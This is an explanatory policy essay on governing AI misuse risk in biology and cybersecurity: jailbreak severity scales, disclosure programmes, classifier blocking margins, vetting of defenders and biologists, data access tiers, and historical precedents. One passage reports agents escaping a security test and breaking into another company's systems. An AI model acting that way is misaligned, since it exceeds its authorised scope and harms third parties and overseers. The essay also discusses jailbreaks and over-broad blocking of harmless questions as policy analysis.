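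An if-then commitment also needs to specify a response to the score. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Companies and governments still need to agree on which severity level justifies restricting a model, and for how long.

### Who wrote the scales, and what others would change

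AI developers led the work on both versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cyber-defenders had some part in the earlier draft because Glasswing also includes security companies. Anthropic also took advice from the government. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the June jailbreak was minor, but described Anthropic as trying to write rules for the whole industry.

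Agreeing early helps because nobody yet knows whose model will fail next, so each developer has reason to want a scale that would treat it fairly whether the failing model is its own or a rival's. In June, by contrast, Anthropic was arguing about its own product, and a rival might have been tempted to exaggerate the danger. But every developer gains from low scores, so a group made up only of developers would still be biased toward them.

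Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises a similar concern and would move the work to a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws, whose founding members come from American security agencies and a bank as well as from AI companies. (The article's author is one of them.)

The bias could matter most in the choice of baseline for capability gain. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called that choice an open question and said that acceptable trade-offs needed "diverse stakeholder input". The new scale compares a jailbroken model with whatever else attackers can get. As models with weak safeguards improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, even though the attacker who uses it is just as dangerous. The Forum warns that a zero doesn't mean a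 jailbreak is harmless.

A technique that works on every company's model is especially difficult to handle because each company could point out that the others' models offer the same help. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scale, addresses this by giving a quarter of its weight to the share of AI companies whose models a technique affects.

Independent defenders would probably add evidence about real attacks. For about two decades they have rated software flaws with CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing repairs by severity alone is no better than choosing at random. CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on the score and now considers factors such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

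The article also argues that jailbreak ratings should reflect what the model is connected to. The same technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot. According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft similarly says that people should judge an incident by its consequences. But a developer can't know every customer's set-up on the day it learns of a jailbreak, so customers would have to adjust the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

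Clinicians might ask how quickly victims could protect themselves. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a score if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, but a hospital may depend on old software that nobody will ever patch. A flaw that a bank can repair overnight could endanger a hospital's patients for months. Clinicians and defenders would also want reviewers to record how a fix would hinder honest users, because the score measures only the danger of leaving a jailbreak open.

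### Whether the four criteria suit biology

Discoverability carries over to biology with little change, because a public technique is easier to obtain than a secret one in either field. Capability gain is much harder to measure in biology. In security, Anthropic could give weaker models the same task and see whether they found the same flaws, but a biological answer can look right and still fail in the laboratory, and finding out may take months. Reviewers would have to rely on biologists' judgement, and virologists' predictions of how beginners would do were poor.

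A jailbreak's breadth matters for a novice, who needs help at every stage. But an experienced scientist may lack only one step, so a narrow jailbreak that supplied that step could be worse than a broad one that explained textbook material. Biologists would want the severity scale to account for which obstacle the answer removes.

The "ease of weaponization" criterion measures the skill needed to use a jailbreak, so its name is misleading in biology. In cybersecurity, the model may carry out much of the attack after the jailbreak, but a biological attacker still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. A biological scale would need a separate criterion for that remaining work and another for the possible harm, including whether the disease spreads between people and whether doctors have a vaccine or treatment. It should also reflect that people can keep using instructions they saved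 before the developer blocked the jailbreak.

Existing work to build on includes *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026), a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology requests without refusing harmless ones. It could help reviewers decide whether a jailbreak had unlocked anything dangerous, though they would still have to judge how much the model's answer helped.

Openness is a harder problem because a detailed biological scale could show attackers which obstacles matter most. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) suggests publishing some results of biological tests, sharing others only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private. Under this approach, choosing the trusted experts matters as much as the scoring.

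*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the federal standards agency, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write common hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would be modelled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. A group of these agencies would include health officials and people who can see secret evidence, but it would also need practising clinicians and independent scientists.

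### Evidence that arrives late or stays inside a company

Panjabi's third trigger requires proof that AI has reduced the need for hands-on experience. If that proof had to come from a laboratory trial like Active Site's, the trigger would fire long after the model that set it off was released.

Karnofsky's remedy is to leave a buffer by acting when quicker tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. This means some unnecessary caution, which OpenAI accepted with GPT-5. But the quicker tests need agreed thresholds too, or a developer can always say that the capability is still some way off.

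Companies also hold much of the evidence. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that the users in Anthropic's five disclosed cases of biological misuse had hidden their countries. One was a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals, according to Panjabi. Anthropic found the cases, judged them, banned the accounts and described the cases publicly. Outsiders would probably never have known about them otherwise. A trigger that forced a company to withdraw a model after such a discovery would also give it a reason to look less hard. The more the agreed action would hurt the company, the more important it is that someone outside can see the evidence.

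Jailbreak reports have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers grade the reports themselves, often by rules that researchers can't see. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told xAI about a universal jailbreak and provided evidence that it had produced guidance on making a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

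OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes for reporting biological jailbreaks, but researchers must sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from telling anyone else without permission. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement, and researchers may warn other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the June shutdown. They want developers to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to sign off on the decision and include it in published statistics.

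Governments also need people to watch for triggers. In 2023 Panjabi had a team that could check emergency-room data. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, relaying a Washington Post report, says the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Biden's term. The White House has since relied on a handful of people, including a part-time RAND employee and a junior fellow without access to classified information.

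### Whether agreement comes too slowly

Experts may not have time to reach consensus during a crisis. The MIT survey's three rounds took months, whereas the June export controls followed a warning by about a day. If virologists, doctors and security engineers first meet after an alarm, the decision will probably be made before they agree on what question they are answering.

The people deciding on mitigations can do the slow work of agreeing on triggers and severity scales beforehand. Panjabi could answer the national security adviser quickly because his team had already argued about what would count as an emergency. Reviewers with an agreed scale could likewise test a cyber jailbreak against other models within hours or days. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes the same approach to policy, proposing that governments establish consensus safeguards now and strengthen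 them as capabilities grow.

That reply is convincing only if the group finishes before the crisis. Anthropic outlined the jailbreak scale in June, and the comment period on its successor runs until late December. The work has taken almost six months, even though the participants are mostly companies and there are strong commercial reasons to hurry. Adding biologists and clinicians is unlikely to make it faster. It would be better to use a provisional rule while people argue about the final one. Even the July draft would have given both sides something to work from in another dispute like June's.

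A rule agreed early can also become obsolete. Suppose a government had decided to impose severe restrictions once a model matched the best team of virologists, which most of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel expected only after 2030. The trigger would have fired by April 2025. Officials would have had to either impose restrictions that few experts seem to have thought necessary, or ignore their own rule and weaken trust in the next one.

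Expiry dates and a review after every major release would help. For severity scales, reviewers could publish two scores, one relative to today's tools and one relative to the tools of a fixed year, such as the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's biological threshold. A jailbreak that scored zero against today's tools and three against the older ones would show that one company had added little to the danger but the industry as a whole had added a lot.

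Some emergencies will not fit any agreed trigger. In July 2026, weeks after Anthropic proposed its scale, OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running with reduced safeguards and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so a scale for rating jailbreaks would not have helped. For such cases, a group could agree on a default response, such as suspending the activity for 72 hours while named experts examine the evidence.

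## Choosing which requests to block and whom to exempt

A developer that uses a safety classifier has to write rules for what counts as a dangerous request. Anthropic calls its rules for biology the classifier's "constitution". Staff use the rules to create training examples of allowed and blocked content, train the classifier on them, and then test how well it sorts new requests and resists jailbreaks. A change to the rules therefore reaches users only after retraining and more tests.

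The rules for Claude Fable 5 block clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, such as professional questions about designing molecules, which could come from a drug company or an attacker. Anthropic also blocks a band of requests between dual-use and clearly benign, which it calls a safety margin, even though these requests are very likely harmless. Clearly benign requests get through.

A margin makes sense because a classifier makes most of its mistakes on requests near the boundary, and because an attacker will try to make a harmful request look just harmless enough to pass. But a developer that uses a margin is knowingly blocking honest people. It can block fewer of them by narrowing the margin, though disguised requests then get through more easily. Or it can train a classifier that tells similar requests apart more reliably, which takes longer but need not reduce safety.

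### A million questions and ten dangerous ones

Suppose that users send a million biology requests, of which ten are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.) The classifier would usually block all ten harmful requests, but it would also block about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 5,000 blocked requests would be harmful.

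This happens because harmful requests are so rare, and even a very good classifier would have the same problem. A block is therefore almost no evidence against the person who triggered it, and Anthropic acknowledges in its usage policy that a block does not by itself mean that someone has broken the rules. A company also can't simply have staff read every blocked request, since they would have to read 5,000 to find one that mattered.

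Here is the same classifier next to a looser one, again with invented numbers:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught, on average | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.9 of 10 | 50,000 |
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.75% | 9.5 of 10 | 7,500 |

The looser setting allows 42,500 more harmless requests and 0.4 more harmful ones, or about 106,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the harmful answer would enable and what honest users lose when their requests are blocked.

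The strict setting is also less safe than the 99% figure suggests, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who rephrased a request 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that blocks one wording will usually block similar ones. A long run of blocked requests from one account is also a warning sign, but attackers can avoid it by splitting a project into small tasks that each look innocent, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out. Partly for this reason, Anthropic decided in June 2026 to keep business customers' traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

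How much a wrongly blocked user loses depends on what they get instead. If a less capable fallback model answers, a student asking about cell division loses almost nothing, but a chemist designing a drug may lose a great deal, because the stronger model's advantage is largest on hard problems. An attacker gets the fallback model too, so the arrangement is only as safe as that model and its safeguards.

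### How Anthropic blocked biology and partly reopened it

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it no longer trusted that approach because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. So when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It later explained that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

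Anthropic reported at launch that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all types of user and includes the blocks on cybersecurity and on copying the model. A biologist would see a fallback in most conversations, while someone using Fable 5 to write software might never see one.

Complaints began in the first week. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, praised Anthropic's results for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. General biologists using it had matched specialists and completed in 16 hours analysis estimated to take 72.5 working days. But it also complained that the public version was refusing biology questions of any kind.

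The argument paused during the June suspension and resumed when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. NDTV Profit collected users' screenshots of blocked questions about how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy. The physician Derya Unutmaz asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, was refused, and called the safeguards nonsense. Fable 5 showed users a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work. Screenshots from annoyed users can't show how often this happened, but they do show that the safeguards blocked questions about material from school textbooks.

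Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. The new version came out on 7 August and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now usually helped people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and gave health professionals more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this meant professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quoted an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the restriction on professional research.

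The 85% reduction is hard to interpret. In August Anthropic applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic also did not publish the number of blocks before or after the reduction, so readers cannot tell how many requests were still being blocked.

Anthropic described the experts as diverse and said that some worked for the company and some didn't. It did not give their names, number or professions, or say what they objected to or whether it followed their advice. The public can't tell whether the group included emergency doctors, who could have explained when a question about a poison is urgent, or consisted entirely of biosecurity specialists.

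Anthropic has not said how many harmful requests the new classifier lets through, which is the most important missing figure. It said it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin. Attackers could use detailed results to find weak spots, which is a fair reason not to publish them, but Anthropic could still give them to an independent tester and publish a rounded figure.

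Anthropic's biology claims had received little outside checking at the time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic had shared a near-final version of the model with outsiders to assess several other risks, such as autonomy, but had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological (CB) risk. It also judged that Anthropic's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence, which is a good reason to seek an independent one.

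### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

While Fable 5 was offline in June, an anonymous biologist published *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argued that every technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new one should first show that it disproportionately helps attackers. The biologist thought Anthropic had not shown this. Governments have also restricted the wrong things before. For example, the United States once put cryptography on its list of controlled munitions.

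The biologist argued that biology advances through slow experiments on living systems, which no amount of reasoning can replace, and thought Anthropic didn't understand this and therefore exaggerated how much good or harm its models can do. The biologist was most afraid that governments would believe Anthropic and require Fable 5's launch restrictions for every future model, which could slow the discovery of treatments for decades. Meanwhile, the biologist expected Chinese models to give everyone the same abilities in under a year.

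Anthropic replies that wrongly blocking a biologist does far less harm than letting an attacker through. The biologist is frustrated and uses a less capable model for a few months, while a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. These programmes have scientists who know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a classifier that blocked only obviously harmful questions wouldn't stop them. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs Anthropic's life sciences work, told Reuters that the company is "always balancing" faster development of medicines against the risk (carried by Business Standard as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*).

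The critics were right to object to blocks on everyday questions. Explaining metamorphosis doesn't help an attacker, and Anthropic removed most of those blocks within two months. Their quick removal also addresses part of the biologist's fear, since the launch restrictions were temporary. A law imposing the same restrictions would have been much harder to correct.

The critics' case is weaker for professional virology. If slow experiments limit how much AI can help an attacker, they also limit how much it can help a drug company, so the argument implies that the block does less harm as well as less good. The biologist could answer that small gains add up across thousands of honest laboratories, whereas a lone attacker needs one large gain. That is reasonable for amateurs but less so for a state programme, which already has laboratories and trained staff and could benefit from small gains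 as a drug company would. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that scores on SecureBio's biology tests keep rising across generations of models, even when refusals are counted as failures. This evidence doesn't come from a developer, but the tests measure ability at individual tasks and can't show how much an attacker would gain.

Anthropic has commercial interests on both sides of this choice. It sells models to drug companies, which is a reason to block less. But it is also moving into biology itself. According to the Reuters story, it has built its own laboratory, bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and plans early-stage drug research in areas that traditional companies neglect. Its scientists used Mythos 5 for molecular design while the public version blocked that work. There is no evidence that Anthropic restricts outsiders to get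 ahead of them, and a spokesperson said that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Still, a company that competes with some applicants has a conflict of interest when it decides whom to exempt.

### How developers vet cyber-defenders

Trusted access lets a developer keep a strict classifier for the public while exempting trusted users. If half of the 50,000 wrongly blocked requests in the example came from professional scientists, exempting those scientists would halve that number without helping an anonymous attacker. The hard part is then deciding who counts as a professional and what they may do.

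The most detailed rules are in cybersecurity. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged its Cyber Verification Program with Project Glasswing and divided the program into three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, so defenders need an exemption. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of what each tier changes, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated multistage attacks five times each.

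| Access | Who can apply | Additional work allowed | Target time for a decision | Result of 50 simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No application | None | None | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, investigating incidents, confirming flaws | Two days | 46 blocked at some point, 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Two weeks | None blocked, 34 succeeded |
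| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | None set | No result reported |

The tiers therefore differ in practice. A defender who only analyses malware gets a model that still blocks most attacks, which limits the damage if Anthropic has admitted the wrong person. The test doesn't show how often Anthropic admits the wrong person or how much ordinary defensive work the lower tier still blocks, though Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

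Anthropic's staff decide who gets access, jointly with the US government for the highest tier. Individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts properly, since a criminal who took over a vetted account would get the same access. A company's own red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses) must show, among other things, that it has a proper security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Security firms can offer as evidence their membership of a recognised professional body or public credit for finding a flaw.

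Vetted users can't freely pass their access on. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet allow products in which customers give the model instructions directly. Enrolled users generally must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse, although some large customers are exempt for now. A hospital or bank might not want an AI company to hold records of its weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

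### How developers vet biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists models with looser restrictions on biology and leaves the other safeguards on. In June, the company planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards entirely for a small group. By September, it was instead offering Mythos 5.1 with "safeguards designed for professional research". Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, all American, by September. It did not give the admission criteria or name the agencies involved in its announcement that month.

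OpenAI built a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, for research in biology, drug discovery and the development of treatments. At its launch in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could use it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Vetted organisations can also use OpenAI's general models for biological work, but must explain what they want to do, according to the company's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

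OpenAI's own staff review applications for GPT-Rosalind and consider, among other things, whether the applying organisation does legitimate scientific research. For an earlier access programme, the company also considered biosafety and security controls. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

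It can be hard to tell whether a request is legitimate. One of the five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September involved a researcher planning risky work on bird flu. Anthropic found that the researcher worked in "a credible institutional context" and that Claude's help was mostly clerical, according to the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park*. In another case, scientists wanted a grant for work that could make a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic didn't know what they intended. Wain-Hobson thinks the only reason to do such work today is to threaten or do harm, but Tom's Guide notes that it can have legitimate purposes.

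The bird flu researcher might have passed an employment check if they had worked in a supported country. To catch such cases, a reviewer has to examine the project as well as the employer, and decide which research is too risky, a question virologists have argued about for years. It would be odd for an AI company to settle that question, since national funding agencies and university biosafety committees have more experience with such reviews. They could share their conclusions with the developer.

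Banning users doesn't always keep them out, either. After Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the grant case, the operator regained access within days. People using the operator's platform also continued to reach Claude through business customers whose data Anthropic did not retain. Rules against passing access to others therefore matter at least as much as the first identity check.

### What happens to people who are refused

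An applicant refused by Anthropic's cyber programme can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and keeps any lower tier that Anthropic has approved. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In *Request access*, OpenAI tells organisations it can't admit to GPT-Rosalind that they may be eligible later. When people reapply, the company that refused them makes the new decision too, whereas an appeal would let someone else examine the original refusal.

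Appeals matter because most refusals of biologists will probably be mistakes. Suppose 10,000 biologists apply, one of them is dangerous, and the vetting wrongly refuses one honest applicant in ten. The vetting would turn away about 1,000 honest people to stop at most one attacker. An independent reviewer could check even a sample of those refusals to find out whether a criterion excluded people for a bad reason, such as working for an employer the staff had never heard of. The reviewer would need to keep some details from applicants, because a full explanation would show an attacker what to change.

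Individuals and small organisations can qualify for exemptions more easily in cybersecurity. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains open-source software can apply for the Defense tier with an identity document and a paid subscription. A small testing firm that belongs to no professional body can qualify for the Red Team tier with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report or client reference from the past year.

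Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* offers one route for organisations with a business agreement and another for laboratories at American universities. A university laboratory in Uganda would need a business agreement, even if it did the same work as one in Ohio. In September it could not have joined Anthropic's programme, although the company said it was working with the US government to admit international partners as quickly as possible.

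Price is a separate obstacle, which developers have found easier to remove. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 subscriptions to scientists around the world, free for a year or at $15 a month for heavier use. The offer is open to people who lead research groups at academic or nonprofit institutions, so it suits small laboratories. But a subscription doesn't lift the biology block, so a virologist with a free account would still get answers from a less capable model until Anthropic verified the virologist.

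Developers have reasons to exempt domestic organisations first. Staff in San Francisco can check an American company's registration more easily than a foreign laboratory's, and the users in Anthropic's misuse cases had hidden their countries. But laboratories in poorer countries are often the first to examine a new outbreak, and blocking their virology questions could delay the warning to other countries. It could also push these laboratories towards downloadable models, which nobody monitors for misuse.

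A developer could let national public health institutes or established regional laboratories sponsor smaller ones, and suspend a sponsor's access if it vouched carelessly. Some sponsors would favour their friends, and some countries have no institute that a developer would trust. Sponsorship would still be fairer than excluding scientists by nationality, and sponsors would know things about a local laboratory that a developer could not learn from documents.

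### Restricting data instead of questions

Classifiers and vetting control people who use a company's model, but they do little about specialised biological models that scientists publish for anyone to download. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues propose acting earlier, by limiting the data available for training such models. They ask governments, research funders and others to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that would be especially useful for misuse with AI.

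The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from 0 to 4, according to how much each dataset could help a model gain worrying abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. Each level adds controls to those of the level below. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) compares the controls to those on sensitive health records and stresses that most biological data would stay open. (The names echo the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated.)

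According to the *Science* paper's abstract, more than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal to prevent the use of AI for harmful purposes such as developing bioweapons. The appeal, which four of the paper's authors had joined, followed a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. It called for a system to control access to data, and the paper expands on that call. Axios also reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the paper's framework, but the other signers did not endorse its five levels or any particular restriction by signing the appeal.

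Restricting data would inconvenience far fewer people than a classifier does. A doctor or student never needs the raw measurements in the top level, so the burden would fall on the scientists who build or test models of dangerous viruses. Reviewers could also assign each dataset a level once, with virologists' help, instead of guessing the purpose of every question. But virologists who want to publish the data shouldn't set the levels alone.

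Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, supports tiers of access but says how much data they would have to cover is an open question, since controls on data about human pathogens alone may not be enough. If more data has to be restricted, the promise that most science would be unaffected becomes harder to keep. Controls also wouldn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and a state with its own laboratories could produce more data.

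General-purpose models may further weaken the plan to withhold specialised data. They beat specialised models in the shell-assembly test that Anthropic cited when it launched Fable 5. If a model can infer such answers from ordinary biology, withholding specialised data will delay attackers less than the proposal assumes. But more dangerous traits are harder to predict, and predicting them may depend much more on rare data.

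BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that restrictions could cause a meaningful delay, but says nobody is running the experiments needed to confirm this. Researchers could train the same model with and without a sensitive dataset, under secure conditions, and compare what the two versions can do. They could then add the data to the version trained without it and measure how much time and computing power it needs to catch up.

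## How earlier expert bodies handled dangerous research and software flaws

Virologists had to decide what to withhold long before AI models could answer questions about viruses. In 2011, two teams found that H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, how much of the papers the journals should publish.

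### Two bird-flu papers and three meetings

The board wanted to publicize the finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which nobody had known for certain, but it feared that the methods would let someone else make such a virus. It therefore advised publishing both papers without the details that could help someone misuse the research, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that the board also worried about accidents, because publication might lead more laboratories to work with the viruses.

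Two more meetings considered the papers by the end of March 2012:

| Meeting | Who took part | What they learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB, autumn 2011 | Board members | The original papers | Publish, but leave out key details |
| World Health Organization (WHO), 16–17 February 2012 | 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka | Unpublished data and explanations from the two researchers | Consensus to publish in full later and to extend a voluntary pause in the research |
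| NSABB, 29–30 March 2012 | 18 voting members, who also questioned the researchers and other experts | Revised papers, unpublished data on the spread of the virus, a classified security briefing | Publish Kawaoka's paper in full (unanimous); publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after revision (12 to 6) |

*WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the people at the WHO meeting as flu and public health experts. The institute that had paid for the studies sent representatives. The participant list posted by Avian Flu Diary (2012) also includes a senior official from Indonesia's health ministry and the editor-in-chief of *Nature*, which was waiting to publish Kawaoka's paper. One member of the NSABB attended, but specialists in weapons or intelligence seem to have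 had little part. A group like this would be likely to think more about how health agencies could use the results than about how an attacker could.

The mix of people can't be the whole explanation, because the NSABB had a broader membership and also changed its mind. By March it had better information, and the majority concluded that the mutations in the revised papers did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Kawaoka's team had used a less dangerous hybrid virus, which killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

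The six dissenters thought the viruses in Fouchier's paper seemed as dangerous as the natural strain, which often kills people. They also doubted the benefits. The majority expected the results to help health agencies watch for worrying changes in wild viruses, but the minority replied that surveillance systems couldn't spot a highly transmissible virus before it had spread. The majority also feared that if the paper wasn't published, other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less.

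The choice of speakers may have affected the board's decision in March as well. The board heard from the two researchers, flu experts, public health officials, journal editors and security experts. Fouchier and Kawaoka could correct a misunderstanding about their viruses better than anyone else, but they also wanted to publish. An outsider can't tell how much of the reversal came from better facts and how much from hearing them from people with an interest in the result.

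The NSABB only advised the health secretary and the director of the NIH, who could have ignored its recommendations. They accepted them, and the journals published both papers by June 2012. The board thought it had become involved too late, since it is much easier to change an experiment at the planning stage than to contain a finished paper. In the same week as the March meeting, the government issued a policy on reviewing dual-use research earlier in the process.

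### What became of the board

On a Sunday night in July 2014, the government dismissed 11 of the NSABB's 23 members by email. Two of them told Reuters they had received no warning (Begley and Morgan, 2014). The dismissals came during a crisis over safety at federal laboratories. Whatever their motive, officials were able to remove almost half of an independent panel at once.

The board now barely functions. In September 2026, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page listed five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meetings after November 2024. The board's April 2024 charter expires after two years unless the government renews it, and the page showed no renewal. A federal statute requires such a board, so officials may yet revive it.

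The board has not finished its task of advising on AI. The government asked it how to test whether AI models can help with dangerous biology, how identity checks could reveal misuse without disrupting honest users, and how to share sensitive models and data. The charter estimates the board's running costs at $147,127 a year, plus a fifth of one employee's time. Together, these annual costs are about a tenth of what Active Site's laboratory trial cost.

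A different panel may take over some of the board's role. On 20 July 2026 the White House replaced the earlier rules on dual-use research with the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave federal agencies 90 days to set up a single independent body to review proposed research that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Its members must include specialists in microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics, public health and law enforcement, among other fields. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and normally finish each review within 90 days. It then makes a recommendation to the agency that would fund the research.

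The panel will judge laboratory proposals, although few official panels have had a mix of professions so well suited to judging AI in biology. The policy generally doesn't prohibit purely computational research, and it leaves AI to a separate group of officials who will monitor developments. In September, NIH said on its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page that potentially dangerous experiments would remain on hold until it had its own rules for applying the policy.

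### A vote on whether to reveal a software flaw

When a US agency discovers a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can either tell the maker, who can repair the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the computers of foreign governments or criminals. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials developed the process in 2008 and 2009 but gave a fuller public account of it only in November 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the NSA.

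Under a White House charter, the agency that holds information about a software flaw recommends disclosing or withholding it. Any other agency with a stake then has five business days to agree or object, according to *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*, a law firm's summary. The National Security Council manages efforts to reach a consensus. An Equities Review Board, with representatives from several departments, can ratify the result or vote on it.

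The agencies weigh four kinds of interest: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. For defence, they consider how many people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw and how quickly users would install a repair. Wide use of a program can be a reason to disclose a flaw, because disclosure would protect more people, but also a reason to keep it secret, because the government would have more computers to spy on. The criteria require agencies to consider both effects, but don't determine which should count for more.

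Private companies and outside researchers have no seat on the board. The health department has no permanent seat either, although it can join cases that affect it. In May 2017, criminals used one of the leaked NSA tools to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England. A hospital representative might have argued for disclosing the flaw it exploited earlier, while the agency using the flaw was well placed to explain what the country would lose by disclosing it.

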